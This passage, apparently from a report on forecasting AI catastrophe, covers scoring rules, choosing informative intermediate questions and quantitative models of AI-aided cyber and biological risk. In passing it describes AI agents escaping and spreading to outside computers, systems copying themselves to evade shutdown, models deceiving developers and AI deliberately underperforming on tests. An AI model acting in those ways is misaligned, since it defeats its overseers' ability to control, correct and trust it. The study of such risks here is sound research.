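A question about extinction can be scored only if the answer is No, because a Yes leaves nobody to score it. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore say 0%, whatever they believe. Lehmann compares this to asking an employee whether the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promising to pay for accuracy afterwards. The employee can collect only if the firm survives, and so has a strong incentive to predict that it will. Void propagation questions don't have this problem, because whether they are void depends on the trigger, which happens or fails before propagation begins.

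Part of the solution is to score forecasts of smaller death tolls, since many people would survive to check them. Scoring them doesn't test the step from a million deaths to extinction.

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions whose outcomes won't be known in time to score the forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth, the best way to match its median is to work hard too.

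When forecasters are rewarded for matching each other's answers, how hard they work depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them could gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues, who give this example, argue that the agreements requiring the least work break down if everybody knows that at least one participant always does the work.

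A test of reciprocal scoring in June 2021 used ten questions whose answers would be known at the end of the month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. It randomly assigned 1,284 participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy (ordinary scoring), a second for coming close to a panel of superforecasters' forecasts (reciprocal scoring), and a third had no incentive to be accurate. Compared with the third group's average error, the median error was 0.53 standard deviations lower in the first group, 0.52 lower in the second and 0.34 lower in the third. On another measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring, and the difference was statistically significant.

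These results are encouraging, but Lehmann notes that ordinary participants were predicting a panel they had good reason to think was better informed. Two groups of equal skill might behave differently when predicting each other. In a second study, Karger and colleagues came closer to this by asking two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters to estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83). But the forecasters' median estimate for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. Later research supported some of the teams' rankings and cast doubt on others, including their choice of a stay-at-home order as the best single policy.

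Sempere (2022) objects in *Better scoring rules* that reciprocal scoring resembles Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges win by guessing which faces the other judges will choose. Forecasters have an incentive to predict the mainstream opinion, even when they think it is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey admitted that their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

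Private knowledge makes this worse. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. That reasoning holds for an obscure article, but not for the confidential test results of an unreleased AI model. An employee who had seen alarming results would expect the other team not to know about them, and so would earn more by ignoring them.

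The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, and Hadshar reports that the participants who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of the risk. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the fifth of them with the best reciprocal scores. Among the AI experts, the median was 3% overall and 0.24% for the top fifth, which was only five people. The lower figures deserve extra weight only if people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting events, and nobody can yet tell whether that is so or whether the top scorers simply knew the prevailing opinion better.

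Some evidence suggests that agreement can stand in for accuracy on ordinary questions. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that a related method was competitive with normal scoring in a geopolitical tournament when there were few questions. Extinction is a harder case because forecasters have never had feedback on anything like it. Reciprocal scores are probably worth using to make people think carefully about the last stage, but organisers should publish them separately and never add them to scores for events that an adjudicator has checked.

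### Half credit

Counting the stages that came true is a poor way to score a partly correct forecast, because it ignores the probabilities the forecasters gave. In the example of A and B, two stages were resolved and one of them happened, so both forecasters would be half right, even though A gave the trigger 80% and B only 20%. Counting also rewards forecasters for adding stages that are almost certain to happen. If B had added an early stage such as "AI companies release new models", B would have been two-thirds right. Under the logarithmic score, a stage that everyone puts at 98% adds 0.02 to everyone's penalty when it happens and leaves the gaps between their scores unchanged.

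When a stage involves a quantity, a sound way to give credit for a near miss is to ask the forecaster for a probability for each of several thresholds and add up the Brier scores. Gneiting and Raftery describe a version for continuous quantities, the continuous ranked probability score, which covers every possible threshold.

Suppose that escaped agents hold 60,000 computers at their peak. One forecaster gave them a 90% chance of reaching 1,000 computers, an 80% chance of reaching 10,000 and a 70% chance of reaching 100,000. Another gave 20%, 10% and 5%. On the 100,000 threshold alone, the second forecaster does far better, with a Brier score of 0.0025 against 0.49, where lower is better. Summed over all three thresholds, the first scores 0.54 and the second 1.45. The first forecaster does better overall because they were nearly right about the scale of the attack, though 0.49 of their 0.54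 comes from overestimating the chance of 100,000.

### Comparing a score with a baseline

A score means little by itself, because some questions are much easier than others. If someone gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance this year and it doesn't happen, they score −0.001, which is almost perfect. Anyone who assumes that this year will be like the last will also get an almost perfect score.

Comparing a forecast with a baseline shows how much the forecaster added. Suppose a simple rule, written down in advance, gave the trigger 90% because agents had escaped the year before, and gave propagation 10% because engineers had contained most earlier escapes. When the trigger happens and propagation doesn't, the rule scores ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 = −0.21. Forecaster A's −0.92 beats B's score but not the rule's, since the rule gave this outcome about twice the probability A did. A was right to expect an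 escape, but so was the rule, and A's probability for propagation was too high.

Simple forecasting rules are hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have resolved so far. Individual experts and superforecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast did better than the individuals, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Questions about AI disasters are often of these kinds too.

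Meteorologists often express the comparison as a skill score, which divides the forecaster's improvement over the baseline by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that only matches the baseline scores 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, so forecasters can sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs. Subtracting the baseline's score avoids this because the forecaster's report can't change the amount subtracted.

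Each stage needs its own baseline. Last year's frequency may work for the trigger, and the share of known escapes that spread may work for propagation. For a societal outcome that has never happened, the best available baseline is usually a published forecast by someone who disagrees.

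## How forecasting tournaments choose intermediate questions

Scoring the early stages of a forecast is worthwhile only if their outcomes help observers predict the later ones. Many questions about AI resolve within a year or two, but most of the answers would barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. Researchers have looked for better questions by linking them to scenarios and by measuring how much each answer would change a forecaster's estimate.

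### Question clusters

Philip Tetlock, a political scientist known for studying superforecasters, and J. Peter Scoblic suggested the first approach in 2020. In a passage quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), they complained that scenarios are often "too panoramic" to be useful, while forecasts are too narrow. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining the two using question clusters, which are sets of short-run questions whose answers indicate which scenario the world is heading towards. Treasurers Roundtable's slide deck on the method, *TR 2021 Strategic Foresight* (2021), calls such questions "signposts".

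Suppose planners have two scenarios for 2030. In one, developers keep their agents under control, and in the other, escapes become routine. The answer to a single question, such as whether a second company will report a break-in by escaped agents before next June, is weak evidence for either scenario. A cluster of questions can provide stronger evidence. If four questions are each twice as likely to resolve Yes in the second scenario as in the first, and are independent within each scenario, four Yes answers favour the second scenario by 16 to 1. If all four depend on the same incident, the ratio is closer to 2 to 1.

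The planners still have to choose the four questions, and they can't reliably tell by intuition which answers would be informative. Tetlock later worked on a study that tried to measure how informative the answers to different questions about AI would be.

### Conditional trees

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers called the ultimate question. The interviewee then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that estimate as much as possible. They picked the best one, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and usually repeated the exercise for about 2050 and 2070.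 The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of how each event would change the probability of extinction.

The researchers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, spent roughly a minute on each. Colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well ranked the questions on their behalf. The researchers used both sets of judgments to pick a short list for a slower survey, in which they recommended spending about 20 minutes per question. The same eight superforecasters took part, along with 11 experts who each answered only a few questions. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 17%.

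### Calculating the value of information

The study ranks questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the ultimate question from the answer. Write U for the ultimate event and c for the intermediate one. Then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U)),

where D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

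D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The whole sum is the improvement in logarithmic score on U that the forecaster can expect from knowing the answer to c.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she would raise her 20% to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't follows from the other three numbers:

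(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%.

The two distances are D(0.28, 0.20) = 0.01835 and D(0.157, 0.20) = 0.00615, so

VOI = 0.35 × 0.01835 + 0.65 × 0.00615 = 0.0104.

That number means little until it is compared with the most Alice could learn. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.500, so the question is worth about 2.1% of the maximum. Dividing by the maximum also lets us compare Alice with someone who starts at 0.1% and has much less uncertainty to resolve.

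A question can have high value if it concerns a fairly likely event that would be moderately alarming, or an unlikely event that would be extremely alarming. A question that is almost certain to resolve one way has little value unless the other answer would greatly change the forecast of catastrophe.

### The highest-ranked questions

The table lists the five questions that the superforecasters found most informative, followed by the experts' favourite in the last row. The values are average percentages of the maximum.

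| Question | Chance, superforecasters | Value, superforecasters | Chance, experts | Value, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without any human intending it, and the world's response is ineffective | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
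| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and fairly cheap to make | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, no aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |

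The ranking is fragile. One superforecaster gave the second question only a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which made the question worth 25% of the maximum for that person. The average for the other seven is about 0.5%, which would put the question well below the one on pathogens. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same person's answers made the same question worth 1.8%. Across the questions due by 2030, the superforecasters' quick and slow valuations were almost uncorrelated (0.03), though they agreed closely for the later questions. None of the differences between questions in either group was statistically significant.

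The second question also has a problem with its wording. It can resolve Yes if AI systems keep 1% of a country's people from a substantial part of their money for a year. According to the question's own text, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 on suspicion of financial crime. That would be over 1% of the population if each account belonged to a different person. If banks handed checks for financial crime to AI, they might come close to the threshold even with software that did exactly what they wanted.

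The two groups apparently read the last question differently. It would have raised the experts' estimates of extinction by about half and lowered the superforecasters' by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned general AI to mean that there might be no general AI. The question covers both unaligned general AI and no general AI, so its answer would not show which had happened.

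The researchers also asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of four leading questions, including the ones on mass deaths and power-seeking. If all four came true, the group's estimate of extinction would be about 11 times as high, and if none did, about a third as high. The group's average starting estimate in this exercise was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey, mostly because one person went from 1% to 4.2%. The increase may be due to news about AI in the intervening months, or to people's tendency, described by Tversky and Koehler, to give an event a higher probability once its possible causes are listed.

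### Are these better than ordinary questions?

For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, such as whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

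The comparison favours the interviews, because most of their 13 questions had passed a filter for informativeness, while the researchers chose the others for popularity. To check the filter, they also included two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of its ranking. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, within the range of the popular questions (0.00% to 0.28%). Two questions are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that experts' questions aren't especially informative unless they have been filtered. An organiser with little money could probably gain a lot by asking a few forecasters to rate existing questions for informativeness, without interviews.

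A high value shows only that forecasters expect the answer to change their minds. The answer may still be poor evidence about extinction. Many of those surveyed initially gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their own overall estimates, and little research has examined whether conditional forecasts are accurate. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the same people again after 2030 to see whether they changed their minds as they had predicted.

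### Sceptics and worried experts

The institute's adversarial collaboration tried to find questions that would bring opponents closer together. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The typical sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the typical worried participant for 31. The worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The discussion therefore barely narrowed the gap, and several participants attributed their changes to outside events. Simple misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

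"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. No one could wait that long to check whether a collapse met the definition, so the participants needed earlier questions.

They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions and made forecasts on 37 of them, all but one due to resolve by 2030. The table shows some of the most informative questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

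| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried group | Their risk estimate if Yes / if No | Chance, sceptics | Their risk estimate if Yes / if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| An evaluator concludes that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
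| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| AI kills people in two separate incidents, the second far deadlier | 5% | 17% / 23% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. This question summarizes well whatever evidence might turn up, but it doesn't identify that evidence, so it doesn't belong to any stage of a scenario. The answers to six questions would have made no difference to the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI models before release.

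Answering the question about the evaluator would do the most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The effect is so small because, as the table shows, a Yes would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten but still leave them at 1%, against 25% for the worried group.

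More encouragingly, for at least half of each group, the person's own best question was worth 5% to 10% of the maximum. These values are probably overestimates, because the highest of 37 noisy numbers is usually too high.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. This limits how much a sceptic can expect any early question to raise their forecast. The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. If the sceptics expect the danger centuries later, both a quiet period before 2030 and some alarming progress by then would fit their view.

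Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that a series of deadly incidents would raise the sceptics' estimate but lower the worried group's. When a reader asked why experts in the conditional trees study expected warning incidents to increase the risk, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that the worried group in the collaboration expected deadly incidents to make society take the danger more seriously. That reason is sensible, but the group's answers were unstable. In an earlier version of the question, on which participants spent about ten minutes instead of an hour, the worried group's median estimate after such incidents was 37%, well above its estimate without them. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about treating a first disaster as a step towards a larger one, since it may also lead governments to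 prevent the larger one.

### Asking a panel what it will say later

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks experts about AI progress. One of its questions describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. The institute originally presented this figure as the probability of that scenario, but corrected the wording after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

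The expected share of a panel that chooses an answer can be very different from the probability that a majority chooses it. If forecasters were all certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", their average answer would be 23%, but there would be no chance of a majority for "rapid". If there were a 23% chance that the whole panel chose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody did, the average would also be 23%, but so would the chance of a majority. An organiser who wants a probability for a stage should ask for the chance that a majority of the panel will say it happened. In any case, a question about the speed of progress concerns what happens before the trigger.

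### Which questions have resolved

Most of the questions from the two studies are still open because their deadlines are in 2030 or later. One of them, on whether an AI system from a leading company would behave deceptively by 2030, has probably already met the conditions for a Yes. The superforecasters gave this a 32% chance and the experts 66%. The question can resolve Yes in three ways. The first is that a leading company reports deceptive behaviour in one of its own advanced models, and several have published test results of that kind. The other two require a formal inquiry or at least $10,000 of damage, and would be stronger evidence of danger. When a question joins alternatives with "or", the weakest one is likely to happen first, and the forecasters may have had a more serious one in mind when they said how much a Yes would change their views.

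The question about disabling a power-seeking system is harder to judge. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking on the system's own initiative, which describes the agents of July 2026 fairly well. But the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, and it is debatable whether stopping the agents counts if the company keeps the model that ran them. A popular question on whether an AI will "escape containment" by 2029 is similarly hard to judge, because it requires the AI itself to end up running on another server. Agents that break into outside computers by sending commands from the server they already run on might not count.

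Scoring the resolved questions now will give a biased result. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve Yes in 2026, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline. The early results will therefore be mostly Yes, which favours whoever gave higher probabilities. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median was higher on 30 of the 37 questions and lower on only four. Its members could look like the better forecasters for several years and then lose that lead in 2030.

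### The missing middle

The next table sorts the leading questions from both studies by stage.

| Stage | McCaslin and colleagues | Rosenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trigger | Deep learning revenue keeps doubling; a deadly pathogen becomes feasible | An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown |
| Trigger | AI deceives its developers; developers try to disable a power-seeking system | Developers try to disable a power-seeking system |
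| Propagation | None | None |
| Societal outcome | AI shuts people out of accounts or voting; AI kills over a million people | AI changes the result of an election; AI kills people in two incidents |

The ten popular questions are even more lopsided. Seven are about what AI will be able to do, and the other three are about public opinion, limits on computing power and whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved alignment. None covers a trigger, the spread of its effects or any harm.

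The questions cover propagation less than any other stage. The power-seeking question covers an AI's attempt to copy itself, but not how many copies it makes or how long they survive. This is a serious gap, because Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed mostly about what would follow a first disaster.

For the imaginary forecaster who gave escape, spread and $1 billion of damage chances of 40%, 25% and 20%, learning whether agents will escape provides 19% of the maximum value of information about the damage. Adding a propagation question could raise that to 49%, the value of learning whether they will both escape and spread. If the harm requires both steps, a question about the later step is always at least as informative as one about the earlier step. The answer takes longer to arrive, but the extra wait is short when agents can spread within days.

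The interview design may have contributed to the gap. Interviewers asked for events by about 2030, 2050 and 2070, and a fast disaster could go from trigger to outcome between two of those dates. Interviewers could correct this by also asking what interviewees would expect to see in the month after each alarming event if nobody managed to contain it.

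## Estimating each stage from evidence

Most of the probabilities so far came from people judging a whole stage at once. Risk analysts usually divide a stage into smaller quantities that someone can count, test or compare with past cases. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research group SaferAI describe a six-step way to do this for AI. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks by people who use AI, though they believe it also suits biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

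### From a scenario to a number

The first step is to choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues list enough of each to make 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and mostly keep attacks that have been common in the past. They acknowledge that this favours familiar dangers over new ones.

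In step two, the analyst splits the scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. The analyst calculates the chance of success by applying the chain rule to the steps of the attack.

Step three is to set a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The figures come from past cases, police and security companies, and an expert reviews them. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to one expert, who objected to all three. The result is reassuring, though honest mistakes are probably harder to spot than planted ones.

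The table gives an invented example for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Chance of then taking over the network | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of then locking the files | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
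| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $81 million | 4.05 |

No single quantity changes much, but together the changes quadruple the damage. On a log scale, the three chances of success account for 58% of the increase.

Steps four and five fill in the "With AI" column. Nobody can yet observe those values directly, so the analyst picks an indicator for each quantity, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for AI). Benchmark scores can be measured, but experts have to judge what the scores imply about the crime. They answer questions of this form: if this is the hardest task the AI can solve, how likely is the attacker to complete this step with its help? Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers as a group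 and revise them.

Step six combines the estimates by simulation. A computer draws a value for every quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times with experts chosen at random. Simply multiplying the best guesses would often give too low an answer, because the ranges are lopsided. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

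(lowest + 4 × likeliest + highest) / 6.

If the damage from a successful attack could be anything from $100,000 to $5 million, with $600,000 the most likely value, the average is $1.25 million. Expected damage in the example is then $169 million a year instead of $81 million.

Expected damage is an average over many possible years, whereas a question about whether damage will exceed a threshold needs a probability. Suppose a rare attack would cost $10 billion and has a 10% chance of happening each year. Expected damage is $1 billion a year, and an analyst might be very sure of that figure, even though nine years out of ten would pass with no damage. Murray and colleagues give the example of being 90% confident that "expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion", which readers could easily mistake for a 90% chance that damage will exceed $1 billion in a given year.

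Forecasting a trigger needs a similar conversion. If AI companies set their agents a million long tasks a year, and one task in two million led to an escape, the expected number of escapes would be 0.5 a year. If escapes are independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. This scenario has no baseline without AI, because there would be no agents to escape.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

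*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

The team invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which alone required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

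The study compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best AI available in October 2025, which solved about 55% of the security puzzles in the Cybench benchmark and 12.5% of the tasks in BountyBench, a harder set based on real software flaws. The other was a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. AI has improved so much since then that the hypothetical level is probably now more relevant.

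With the AI of 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur email fraud. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But the two falls may be largely an artefact of the ranges it gave, which tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The estimates for the higher level of AI were well above those for 2025.

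None of the four main quantities drove the increase in every scenario, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. In their summary, Murray and colleagues say AI helped most with three steps of an attack: getting into the target's systems, running malicious code there, and causing the final damage. Their detailed results add moving through the network and gaining higher permissions. The pattern varied a lot between scenarios, and in a few the estimated chance of getting in fell.

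The human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the model's. If the model erred in the same direction elsewhere, the other eight results are too low.

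The humans made mistakes too. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value with AI that was only a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

Each attack in these models has a single target, so they don't cover attacks that spread from one organisation to others. Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, come closer by modelling worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, that destroy data. They divide the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and conclude that the main obstacle is finding a rare kind of flaw that lets a worm spread without any user's help.

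### The yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants estimated this final probability directly, under different assumptions.

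| Assumption | Median expert's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the first kind of safeguard, AI companies would keep their most advanced models private and block attempts to get around their restrictions. Under the second, the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Judging by the medians, the two together would remove about 90% of the added risk.

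The Forecasting Research Institute's survey covered thirteen possible AI capabilities, and most experts expected them to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025. The institute also thought it likely that AI had met a second condition, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

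An expert who had forecast 1.5% if AI passed the virology test should have moved to about 1.5% once it did, unless other news lowered the estimate. But when the institute surveyed 77 people later in 2025 about a similar disaster in 2028, the median was again 0.3%. The two groups differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. Passing the test may have seemed less alarming once it happened than when it was hypothetical.

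### A trial of one step

The later survey accompanied an experiment that tested one step of the biological scenario. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the experiment's result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards.

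| | Completed all three tasks, internet only | Completed all three tasks, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. If AI had raised the success rate to 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. At a true rate of 10%, it would have been about one in ten. So the trial refutes the median prediction for the AI of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

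Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to estimate the risk if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate was then 0.7%. So even a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double their original estimate, presumably because an attacker must also complete many other steps.

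### What would count against a model

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but Murray and colleagues concede there is little data on harm AI has already caused. Observers would learn little by waiting for the final outcome, as with Shlegeris's 20%. Ten years without an epidemic would be only 1.13 times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.3% as with one of 1.5%.

Cybercrime happens often enough to allow better tests. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and consistent yearly statistics show no effect, this is significant evidence against the model, and analysts should re-examine its estimates and structure. The forecaster has to publish a range as well as a central figure, because a year with no increase would hardly contradict a forecast that ranged from no change to a fiftyfold increase.

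A forecast of total damage can be clearly wrong even if its estimates of the attackers' abilities were right. The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, so damage may stay flat if companies fix their software faster. It is therefore better to test the parts of a model separately. One of the ransomware models predicts a large rise in the number of attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect security companies to be able to see a rise of that size, so its absence would count against that part of the model regardless of the total damage.

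Proving that AI caused such a rise is harder, because AI and crime are both changing quickly. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper on open problems draws on a workshop with 22 experts, note that public records of software flaws typically omit whether AI was used in an attack. As more criminals adopt AI, attacks made without it also become harder to find for comparison. A randomised trial avoids both problems, and Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for cybersecurity trials before the results are known. However, a trial can check only one part of a model, and nobody can run a realistic trial with a hostile state's best hackers.

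Agreement between the language model's estimates and the human experts' is a weaker check, because both could be wrong, particularly if they rely on the same published reports. Jackson and colleagues also warn that asking AI systems to estimate the risks of AI could be circular, since more capable systems might bias their answers.

### Disagreements about dependence and detail

Most current models treat their quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. The SaferAI models account for some of this dependence by tying several steps to the same benchmark scores. But they leave out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, even though easier crimes should attract more criminals.

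Suppose AI tools are equally likely to prove weak or strong. If they are weak, criminals make 1,000 attempts and 2% succeed. If they are strong, criminals make 3,000 attempts and 10% succeed. The expected number of successes is 160, the average of 20 and 300. An analyst who averaged the attempts and the success rates separately would get 2,000 × 6% = 120, which is a quarter too low.

Touzet and colleagues also complain that published estimates tend to overlook such links. But including them requires many more estimates, because someone has to judge how strongly each pair of quantities is related. Five quantities form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra guesses may add more uncertainty than they remove. It is usually easier to estimate one shared cause separately, as Carlsmith suggested. An important candidate is the possibility that an AI is more capable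 than it appeared in tests, perhaps because it deliberately underperformed. If so, every estimate based on those test results would be too low.

Analysts disagree about how finely to divide a scenario. Murray and colleagues favour fairly small steps because these are easier to estimate and help defenders see where an attack is most likely to fail. They accept, though, that too many steps can make a model less accurate. Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justified much complexity and saw a risk of false precision. Many preferred to compare several imperfect models. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same safeguard first, a government choosing between safeguards can still use them.

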